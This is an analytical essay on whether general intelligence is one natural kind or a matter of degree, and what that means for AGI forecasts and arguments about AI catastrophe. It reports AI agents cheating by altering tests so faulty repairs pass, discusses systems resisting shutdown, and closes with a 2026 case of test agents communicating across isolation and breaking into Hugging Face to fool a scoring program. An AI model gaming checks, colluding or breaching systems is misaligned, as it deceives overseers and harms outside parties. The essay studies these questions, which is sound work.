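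*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, also change suddenly at the same point in training. This suggests that something in the model has reorganised, but the measures aren't independent, because a model that starts producing whole words will change both its word lengths and its vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

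Even if every reported jump were real, the jumps would not mark a single boundary, because they happen at very different scales. In Wei and colleagues' list, working through long additions on a "scratchpad" began to help at about 9 × 10¹⁹ training operations, while the ability to compare the meanings of words appeared at 2.5 × 10²⁴, nearly 30,000 times as many. The other abilities on the list appeared in between. A series of increasingly large models would then gain abilities one by one, like the row from the thermostat to the bookkeeper. Evidence for a boundary of intelligence would be a point at which many unrelated abilities appeared together, preferably with a change inside the network that explained why.

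The jumps are also weak evidence that intelligence is one universal process. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how realists count both sudden jumps and steady improvement as support for this view, and if both results support it, neither is a good test. Better scores, whether they rise suddenly or slowly, also cannot settle the pluralists' question of whether a model that gives the right sums uses the same mechanism as a person who adds.

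Some people think we can recognise general intelligence without finding a boundary. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, discusses a commentary in *Nature* which argues that language models already have it. The commentary sets a standard of performance, defining general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of abilities and using clear examples to show how much is sufficient. Salvaggio's objection is about mechanism. He argues that calling the models intelligent suggests a humanlike process behind results they achieve in other ways. But even for judging performance, the commentary's method may not give a verdict on the payroll agent, which matches a good bookkeeper on some tasks and not on others.

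## What each view does for forecasts of AI

To predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, a forecaster has to specify the event, decide how people will know it has happened, and estimate a date from past progress. It makes sense to compare that date with other people's only after this is done. A system as uneven as the payroll agent makes each of these steps harder.

If general intelligence is a natural kind with a sharp boundary, the arrival of AGI is a single event. Different tests all detect the same thing, so AI systems should start to pass them at about the same time. If the kind has vague borders, the passes could be more spread out but should still come fairly close together. If general intelligence comes in degrees and has no natural cut-off, there is no such event to predict. We can forecast how capable AI will be in 2030, but a date for AGI will depend on how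 much capability we decide to require.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

Some definitions describe an underlying ability. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite set of puzzles could establish that a system has this ability, so the foundation treats its benchmarks as evidence and warned in advance that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI.

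Other definitions specify the results a system must achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces. A footnote describes the same event slightly differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

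The institute also specified that AGI exists once more than half of the panel agrees that it does. This resembles the theory that Proudfoot finds in Turing, on which the judgement of suitable observers settles whether a machine is intelligent. The rule guarantees an answer even for a borderline system, but it requires each panelist to predict how soon the others will change their minds, as well as how fast AI will improve. A forecast that 23 per cent of a panel will choose some description of AI in 2030 is also easy to mistake for a 23 per cent chance that the description will be true. The institute reworded an earlier report after readers pointed this out.

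*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of which human abilities go together in test scores. All ten count equally, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and the increase came mainly from handling images and sound, taking in much more text at once and doing better mathematics.

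This definition combines a graded score with a fixed threshold, and the two can lead to different forecast dates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100 per cent in early 2029. But a system that could not store long-term memories at all could still score 90 per cent, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models were especially weak at storing them. A system reaches 100 per cent only when its slowest-improving ability does, and the average is a poor guide to when that will happen. AI Frontiers recommends estimating how long each remaining gap will take to close. It considers visual processing and continual learning (learning new things after training has ended) the hardest that remain.

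The choice of human abilities also needs a defence. An adult who can reason well about a spreadsheet can almost always remember last week's meeting, so an employer seldom needs to test both. But that pattern comes from research on people, and the factor analyses of language models found different groupings of abilities. Matching a well-educated adult on ten human abilities is a reasonable target for anyone who wants to replace a human worker, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that AI will gain all ten together.

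### Four signs of "weakly general" AI

A question on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, lets us test whether signs of AGI arrive together. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users when a system would first meet four requirements, all easy for a typical college-educated person. A single system must meet all four, so developers can't combine four specialised programs.

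One requirement uses Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Another uses the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The third is to pass a Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. The last uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a pyramid full of traps and locked doors. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a March 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who cited a post by Stefan Schubert.

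| Requirement | First system credited with it | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile, from images of the pages | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| A Turing test at the Loebner silver level | GPT-4.5 | 2025 |
| All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | None by March 2026 | – |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The credit to GPT-3 is generous, since OpenAI reported that even the later GPT-4 scored only 87.5 per cent on Winogrande, which is listed in the question as an example of a robust set. The SAT requirement allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can hardly check for a model trained on much of the internet.

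Whether an AI has passed the Turing test is even harder to settle. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a study in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5, which had been told to act like a person, 73 per cent of the time. But judges in past Loebner contests asked Winograd questions, which suggests they questioned more closely than people do in a casual chat. The contest doesn't settle the matter either, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was resolved as "ambiguous". In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, forecasters put the chance at 60 per cent before the question closed, but even if the answer were yes, people would still argue about how strict the test should have been.

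The requirement for the Atari game is easy to misread, although it looks precise. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms, so a report that a system has finished the level does not show that it visited every room. Programs designed to explore such games do reach every room. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two of them reached the last room in about 60 per cent of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. At 60 frames a second that is 195 to 200 hours, about twice the limit. A faster version of either program would still not count, because it could not sit the SAT.

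By Mollick's dates, AI met the first requirement in 2020 and still had not met the last nearly six years later. If we start with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3, the gap is still three years. This is some evidence against the idea that AGI is a single event, because a person who met three of the requirements could almost certainly learn to meet the fourth.

It is not strong evidence, though. A defender of the kind view can say that the early requirements were bad tests because a system could pass them with narrow skills. The Atari requirement may also remain unmet only because few people have tried the game with a recent language model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, explores unfamiliar games very efficiently. On 96 per cent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of such games, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them.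 Those games are turn-based, however, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires quick reactions.

Whether signs arrive together also affects how to calculate a forecast. Suppose that each of the four requirements has an 80 per cent chance of being within reach of AI by the end of 2028. If the four are independent, the chance of all four being within reach is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. If one underlying change would bring all four, the chance is 80 per cent. Two forecasters could therefore give each requirement the same chance and still differ by a factor of about two on AGI, because only one of them thinks general intelligence is a natural kind.

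The medians on Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. Each median is the date by which forecasters think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The site's second question, about the first "general" AI system, adds a harder Turing test and requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The earliest median in the table comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and those for October 2025 come from Anthony's question page.

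| When | "Weakly general" AI | First "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the year to July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 15 months further away, although AI systems were improving throughout. Forecasters may have doubted that anyone would run the Atari test or agree on the Turing test. They still took seriously the possibility that a qualifying system would exist by 23 September 2026, since the latest figures put a quarter of the probability before that date. The remaining uncertainty may be less about AI than about when someone will run the Atari test.

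### From a threshold to a date

Someone who thinks intelligence is graded can avoid many of these problems by forecasting a quantity, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. If the best model now scores *C* and the top score rises by *r* points a year, the top score will reach a threshold *T* after (*T* − *C*)/*r* years.

Suppose the best model scores 165 and the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, roughly its recent rate. The accountant would call a system AGI at 180 and the programmer at 190, so the accountant would expect AGI in a year and the programmer in 20 months. Their forecasts differ by eight months because they define AGI differently. They can agree about everything else, including what AI will be able to do on any given day.

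| Points gained per year | Time to reach 180 | Time to reach 190 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |

This calculation assumes steady growth. If progress slows, the same ten points represent a longer delay, and if the index levels off at 185, it will pass the accountant's threshold for AGI but never reach the programmer's. The growth rate matters more when the threshold is further away. A threshold of 181 is only 16 points away, but for a threshold of 225, a forecaster who expects 10 points a year instead of 15 will give a date two years later.

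A more basic assumption is that both people accept the index as a measure of what they care about. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that success at narrow tasks lies on a path to general intelligence. She borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened calling such success progress to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a Moon landing. If the programmer's real worry is the renamed columns, the dispute is not about ten points, and no index score will persuade him.

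People can also check a forecast of a quantity sooner than a forecast of AGI in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses to measure progress on software tasks. A model has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

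We can also compare such forecasts with one another. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until around 2030, and going from 3.4 to eight hours by then would mean doubling only about every three years. The experts may have had a reason to expect such a slowdown, and a panel's medians may not match any one person's opinion. Still, we can ask the experts to explain the slowdown. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028.

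### Choices inside the graded measures

Graded measures still require choices, but the choices are about how to measure. The mouse's score for wanting cheese, for example, depended on which variables researchers chose.

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it without any instructions. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test and 99.9 per cent in another because the tests used different "harnesses", the software that connects the model to the game.

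ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra use features that OpenAI designed for it, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. The two best scores also came from runs with different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

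| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At the low setting, changing the harness changes the score by 80 points. A Metaculus question about when an AI system would first score 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore have had two correct answers in September 2026, "today" and "not yet", depending on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher score and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

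ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a customer could get from the product. Choosing between them is again a choice of boundary, since a model that keeps its own reasoning can succeed where the same model with only its notes fails. Both scores are valid, but forecasters have to state which conditions they mean.

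METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50 per cent success rate depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider these figures robust. An agent might cheat by altering a test so that its faulty repair passes. The payroll firm would count that as a failure, because its staff would still get the wrong pay. Someone who wants to know how long an agent can pursue an aim of its own might count it as a success, or at least as evidence of ability.

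If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals more than ten months of progress, and the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 18. The choice of how to score cheating could therefore move a forecast more than twice as much as the ten-point disagreement between the accountant and the programmer. That choice is also harder to notice, because everyone reports the result as "the time horizon".

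The graded view still has an advantage here. All three of METR's figures describe the same attempts, so a reader who dislikes one rule can use another and calculate how much the choice matters. People who disagree about whether Astra "is AGI" often can't do a similar calculation.

### Why the published dates differ

The latest Metaculus median for the first general AI system is November 2030, while the institute's experts gave 2050 and its superforecasters 2047. The institute's stricter definition explains only part of this gap.

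A small part comes from the way the question was asked. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 80 per cent of one half, or 40 per cent. On the same assumption, the experts put the chance at 75 per cent by 2065, which is 60 per cent overall. Drawing a straight line between these two overall chances gives a median of about 2057, so the comparable gap is nearer 27 years than 20.

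The same site's users answer both Metaculus questions, so comparing them shows how much a definition can matter. In the table of medians, the stronger definition adds three to six years to the forecast. The institute's definition might add more, because it covers every non-physical occupation and sets a very high standard in each, though it is less strict in one respect, since it requires no robot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics is lagging, which could make the Metaculus definition harder to meet than one about remote work. It also criticises the Metaculus definition as too easy in another way, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

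Forecasters can disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they use the same definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters answered a question that used the Metaculus definition, and their median estimate was a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. In October of that year, Metaculus users gave a 50 per cent chance by 2040. The two groups must have had different expectations about progress, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters may have moved closer to Metaculus users since then, because the 2022 survey took place before ChatGPT led many people to expect AGI sooner.

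A difference of a few years between forecasts may well come from different definitions of "AGI". A difference of two or three decades probably also reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which a shared definition would not remove. Someone who thinks intelligence is a natural kind might expect the various definitions to converge on one date as AI improves. In these figures, the gap between the dates for the two Metaculus questions has shrunk from 68 months in October 2025 to 38, but the gap between any two forecast dates tends to shrink if both get nearer.

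### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Information Age, he expected people to look back and say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

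Brockman's remarks fit the graded view well. If AGI has no sharp boundary, it can be reasonable to say that we are in the blurred region and that the date is partly for historians to choose. But he also gets the publicity of announcing an event without saying what would have shown that it had not happened. His remarks would not settle the Metaculus question about general AI. Developers can settle it by stating confidently and credibly that their system meets the listed criteria, and Brockman's reference to "the AGI era" does not do that.

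Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced a few days later that AGI had arrived. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, called this kind of announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agrees that Huang never defined the term. It also criticises Marcus, who had helped to develop a definition of AGI but then turned to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks some of those requirements describe superintelligence. Using its own criteria from August 2025, Forrester concludes that AGI is here, though barely competent.

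Marcus made the bet, at odds of 10 to 1, with Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and expects faster progress. At the time, one of Marcus's readers made the same complaint as Forrester, that few people can write a Pulitzer-quality book or make a Nobel-quality discovery. The complaint seems right if AGI means the abilities of an ordinary educated adult. It is less clearly right if AGI means abilities as broad as those of humans taken together, since some humans win Nobel prizes.

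Critics often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, but whether that is a fault depends on which view is correct. If intelligence is a natural kind, improving the tests is normal science. Prospectors who had mistaken pyrite for gold were right to adopt better tests, and nobody accused them of changing the definition of gold. If intelligence is graded, someone who raises the standard after a model meets it has only chosen a new threshold. A sceptic who claims to be improving the test should therefore say what the old one failed to detect and predict a specific failure that the system will show. Marcus could do this for Astra. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes his first reaction from his newsletter. He wrote that reports suggested a genuine advance, and he was pleased that the model builds symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, which he had long recommended.

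ARC Prize has a better record in this respect. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it predicted that AI systems would remain less efficient than people, so that even a successful one would need many more actions. When Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, the foundation said its prediction had failed. It still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often doesn't. Chen and colleagues had argued months before Astra, in the *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio criticises, that language models already had general intelligence. The earliest and latest dates given for AGI are therefore years apart, even among people who have read the same test results.

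### A date or a curve

The payroll firm has to decide when to stop training new bookkeepers. If AGI is one event, the firm can plan around a single date, November 2030, and its bank, its staff and the local college can use the same date. But any dispute about the definition of AGI could then upset the plan. The firm would have had to rewrite it when the median forecast moved by almost two years between July 2026 and the next figures. The event may also depend on whether a robot can assemble a model car, which has nothing to do with payroll.

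On the graded view, the firm could instead plot how reliably agents complete a month's payroll without help, extend the curve, and stop training bookkeepers when it passes, say, 99.5 per cent. Arguments about the word "AGI" wouldn't affect this plan. But the firm has to choose the threshold itself and keep checking the curve, and the college can't use the firm's threshold because it trains people for many employers. A law or contract that takes effect "when AGI arrives" has the same difficulty. It could specify 185 points on an index instead, but the parties would then have to agree on that score, on who runs the tests and on which harness they use.

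## What each view does for reasoning about AI risk

Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems will escape human control and kill or disempower most of humanity. People who argue for this conclusion usually call the systems "intelligent". A dispute about what intelligence is could therefore undermine their arguments, depending on how much each step relies on the word.

### The argument, premise by premise

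Versions of the argument differ, but most have premises like these:

1. Developers will build AI systems that surpass people at achieving goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with what people want.
3. A system with almost any ambitious goal will seek means that are useful for most goals, such as money, computing power and not being switched off.
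4. The systems will still behave this way in conditions where nobody has tested them, including conditions where they could win a conflict with people.
5. People will not manage to stop them.

It follows that some AI systems will cause a catastrophe.

The third premise, usually called instrumental convergence, became widely known through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent whose only goal is to keep a payroll free of errors has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't correct anything once it is off.

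All five premises have to be true, so moderate doubts about each can make the conclusion unlikely. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 33 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent each, about 3 per cent. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did a similar calculation with six premises of his own and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith defined the dangerous systems by their capabilities, their planning and their awareness of their strategic situation, and didn't need the word "intelligent".

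| Premise | What "intelligent" contributes | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surpassing people | Shorthand for success at many goals | Measured success |
| 2. Conflicting goals | Very little | – |
| 3. Useful means | The ability to see which means would help | Evidence of planning |
| 4. Untested conditions | A reason to expect the same behaviour there | Nothing obvious |
| 5. Failure to stop them | Shorthand for being hard to outwit | Results of contests between people and AI |

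Dennett's approach makes most of the argument easier to state. Premises 2 and 3 require only that we can predict a system's behaviour by crediting it with goals, whether or not those goals are "real" in Searle's sense. If a system copies itself to another computer whenever someone tries to switch it off, that person has the same problem whether the system wants to survive or only behaves as if it does. A sceptic therefore has to say which of the predictions would fail, and the common reply that language models merely predict text, and so want nothing, doesn't do that.

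This approach also separates how much a system can do from how persistently it pursues goals. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) base regulation on this distinction. They complain that most tests of AI agents mix the two, for instance by counting completed tasks. They propose measuring agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how long it works without asking anyone, and how hard it keeps trying when blocked. Regulators could then limit agency more strictly in dangerous settings, however capable the agents were, and insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. For example, the payroll agent could remain excellent at bookkeeping but be required to stop and ask someone after its second failed repair.

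Boddy and Joseph propose reading these qualities from a model's internal activity and turning them up or down. This is a hypothesis, and they report no experiments. The limits would also need a reference frame, since an agent can be persistent about one goal and indifferent to another. But the proposal shows that someone can take catastrophic risk seriously and regulate it without first deciding which systems are intelligent.

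### Beyond the tested conditions

Premise 4 is harder for the stance view. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay that Jack Koch posted under the name jbkjr, recommends that AI safety researchers stop debating whether systems "are" agents and ask how well the intentional stance predicts them. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed with most of this but thought it left the argument for risk incomplete.

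In the argument for extinction risk from AI, an AI system does something new once it is deployed, and this leads to our extinction. The usual explanation for why it would act so differently from what we have seen is that it is goal-directed and has the wrong goal. But suppose "goal-directed" means only that we can predict the system's behaviour well by taking the intentional stance. Everything we have observed happened in situations where humans did not go extinct. Shah asked why we should expect the stance to keep working in a situation where the prediction it gives is "causes human extinction".

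An agent's good record at one kind of job may be weak evidence of how it will do at another. Suppose the payroll agent has completed 1,000 payrolls without a serious error. If the next payroll is similar, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.3 per cent, because at any higher rate we would probably have seen one by now. This reasoning fails if the next job is different, such as managing the firm's bank accounts with nobody checking.

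More payrolls wouldn't help the manager tell whether the agent is trying to pay people correctly or trying to pass the firm's checks. If both hypotheses predicted all 1,000 results equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, so a manager who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the first is still at 9 to 1. The hypotheses disagree only about what the agent will do when it can pass a check without getting the pay right. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point about formal measures. If the model behind a measure leaves out something important, such as the influence of other agents, the measure's estimate of a system's goals will fail to predict what the system does next.

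Koch replied that we can demand more of the stance by requiring our description of a system's beliefs and goals to predict its behaviour in new conditions too. To build such a description, we would need to know something about the system's internal workings and how training shaped it. He accepted that these are additional assumptions the stance can't supply, but thought the stance makes clear what they have to explain. Shah agreed, and his list of what could fill the gap included details of how a system works, extrapolation from measured trends, and analysis of which solutions training tends to favour.

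So both of them ended up wanting what the natural-kind view would offer. Chemists know that a new lump of gold will dissolve in mercury without testing it, because they know it is gold. If goal pursuit in people, animals and machines belonged to one natural kind, we could use the cases we know to predict how a new machine would behave with more power than any machine has yet had.

The natural-kind view supports such inferences only for properties that belong to the cluster. People and crows protect themselves, but so do woodlice, and natural selection would have favoured self-protection in all three whether or not it was connected with intelligence. The fact that clever animals avoid death is therefore poor evidence that a clever machine will. A better argument for premise 3 is that any system able to plan can work out that being switched off would frustrate its plans. This argument doesn't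 depend on evolution, but it requires a system that plans far enough ahead and cares about outcomes after the point when someone might switch it off.

The theorem about world models similarly lets us infer something about an agent's knowledge, since an agent that succeeds at many long goals must have learned how its environment works. It doesn't let us infer the agent's aims, because agents with opposite aims can share the same accurate knowledge. So even if intelligence is a natural kind, we may be able to predict that a system will be competent in new conditions but not what it will use that competence for.

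### The sharp left turn

This gap between competence and goals is central to one of the best-known arguments for pessimism. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that some AI system will eventually start to work well far outside its training conditions, and will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He predicts that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intended, will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

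His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which at the time helped them do so. Even when people came to understand evolution, they did not start eating and having sex in order to spread their genes, and they invented contraception. The abilities that selection produced also worked in laboratories and on the Moon, but people's desires no longer reliably led to reproductive success.

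Soares explains the difference with the idea of an attractor, a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Nearly all ways of training a system reward accurate beliefs and effective plans, and the principles of good reasoning are the same everywhere. Training therefore pushes different systems toward similar abilities. Nothing comparable pushes them toward the goals their developers intend, because good reasoning can serve any goal.

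He imagines a company that trains its systems to let certain characters remove them from video games, to avoid strip-mining a simulated world and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. When a system then makes the turn, it gets even better at avoiding wishful thinking, because that helps with every goal, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because being shut down helps with hardly any.

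Soares's argument relies on the kind view more than it may appear to. It concerns intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which he says humans have and chimpanzees don't, and it doesn't require systems that redesign themselves. If abilities arrive one at a time and at very different scales, as the studies of emergent abilities in language models suggest, there may be no single turn. Alignment would then fail in one area while the system was still too weak in others to do much damage. That would be a reason for more hope, but only if developers noticed the failures and acted on them.

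Soares grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee such problems and adjust their training. Some critics doubt that one system could get so far ahead, because larger actors such as governments would already have slightly weaker AI to hold it back. Soares responds that the appearance of our species sharply increased how fast and how high animals can travel, and with how much cargo. He mentions the possible reply that the invention of culture explains this increase, but doesn't argue against it. The reply deserves an answer, because if the increase came from thousands of years of accumulated culture, it is a poor model for a change inside one AI system over a few weeks.

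Other writers have argued that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, presents this case and traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how autonomously the systems will work. One reason to expect good judgement to generalise further is that judging is often easier than doing. Most of us can tell that a bridge has collapsed without being able to build one, and a system might likewise recognise a terrible outcome in a field where it can't yet achieve much. The reviewer is mostly pessimistic, which seems reasonable for systems that work alone for long periods, because a system can recognise that an outcome is terrible without being motivated to avoid it.

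The prediction is also hard to test before it matters. Soares says that good answers to moral questions would not count as evidence against him, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He says his mind could be changed by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by AI that passes certain thresholds of ability without any sharp turn. But he doesn't specify the thresholds and expects to recognize them when he sees them, so he and his critics can interpret the same progress in opposite ways.

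### Bounded services and slower growth

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could come to perform practically any task, including developing better AI, as a large collection of services rather than as a single powerful agent. Each service would do a bounded job with limited time and resources. If a payroll system had a fault, for example, one service might find it, a second might suggest repairs and a third might test them. None would have an aim that outlasted its job.

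If Drexler is right, premise 1 could be true of the whole collection while premises 2 and 3 are false of every part. His account fits the view that intelligence is many things and comes in degrees, since a firm could buy as much of each ability as it needed. The usual objection is that customers want an agent that takes a vague instruction and works until the job is done, not hundreds of services to coordinate. Companies now sell such agents. Drexler's account is therefore more convincing as a description of what developers could build than as a forecast of what they will build.

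In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond us. He doubts that growth would be this fast because good ideas usually get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at whichever step is slowest, and it eventually meets physical limits.

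How quickly a system improves depends heavily on whether each doubling of its ability takes less or more time than the one before. Suppose that its ability, on some scale, doubles in the first year in both cases. If each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and any number of doublings takes less than five. If each takes 25 per cent longer, ten doublings take about 33 years.

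We can't tell from recent measurements which case we are in, because AI companies have been adding money, chips and staff as well as help from their own systems. Slow growth also wouldn't refute every argument for catastrophe, since Soares's turn requires only one system general enough to be dangerous, however long it took to build. Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who expect so little warning that nobody could respond, so it applies mostly to premise 5.

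### Realists, pluralists and their priorities

Oldenburg and colleagues think that people's views about intelligence explain much of their disagreement about AI risk. Realists, who regard intelligence as one universal capacity, worry most about superintelligence. They look for general methods of alignment and favour internationally agreed rules based on how capable a system is. Pluralists, who think there are many kinds of intelligence that can't be compared on a common scale, are most concerned with particular harms, such as biased software in criminal courts, misinformation and lost jobs. They prefer separate rules for each use of AI.

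Someone who believes that one capacity underlies success at everything may plausibly conclude that a single system could become dangerous in every way at once, because a system that keeps improving in mathematics would also be getting better at manipulating people. A pluralist sees no reason to expect this and focuses on harms that are already happening.

But neither view requires the priorities usually associated with it. A system skilled in only one area could cause a catastrophe, for instance by disabling hospitals and power stations, so pluralists have as much reason as realists to fear such a system. Deutsch believes in a universal capacity, but he thinks people already have it, so on his view there is no higher kind of mind to fear. A realist might also expect progress to be slow, or alignment to be easy.

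Laws don't divide neatly between the views either. Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it sorts AI systems by their use. The act also regulates capability in general, through separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

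Oldenburg and colleagues make some of these concessions themselves. They treat realism and pluralism as the ends of a continuum and mention researchers who work on both sorts of risk. Their paper is an interpretation of the literature, so it can't show how strong the link is. A survey could measure this by asking researchers separately whether intelligence is one thing, when they expect very capable AI and which risks they would fund. Beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how much future generations matter might well predict people's priorities better than any belief about intelligence. People may also choose a theory of intelligence that suits the risks they already worry about.

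### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Many people had at first assumed that the agents were looking for the test's answers, an assumption that the newsletter Platformer, among others, later corrected.

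About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had test problems that could not be solved as instructed. METR's statement about what the agents wanted is an attribution in Dennett's sense, and it is useful to ask what it predicts that rival attributions don't.

| If the agents mainly wanted | We would expect them to | METR found |
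|---|---|---|
| The answers | Lose interest once they had them | They could work out the answers about two days before the attack |
| To pass their own tests | Refuse to risk their own scores | Some risked failing in order to get information for the others |
| To deceive people | Hide their written reasoning as well as their actions | They tried to disguise actions, but showed no interest in hiding their reasoning |
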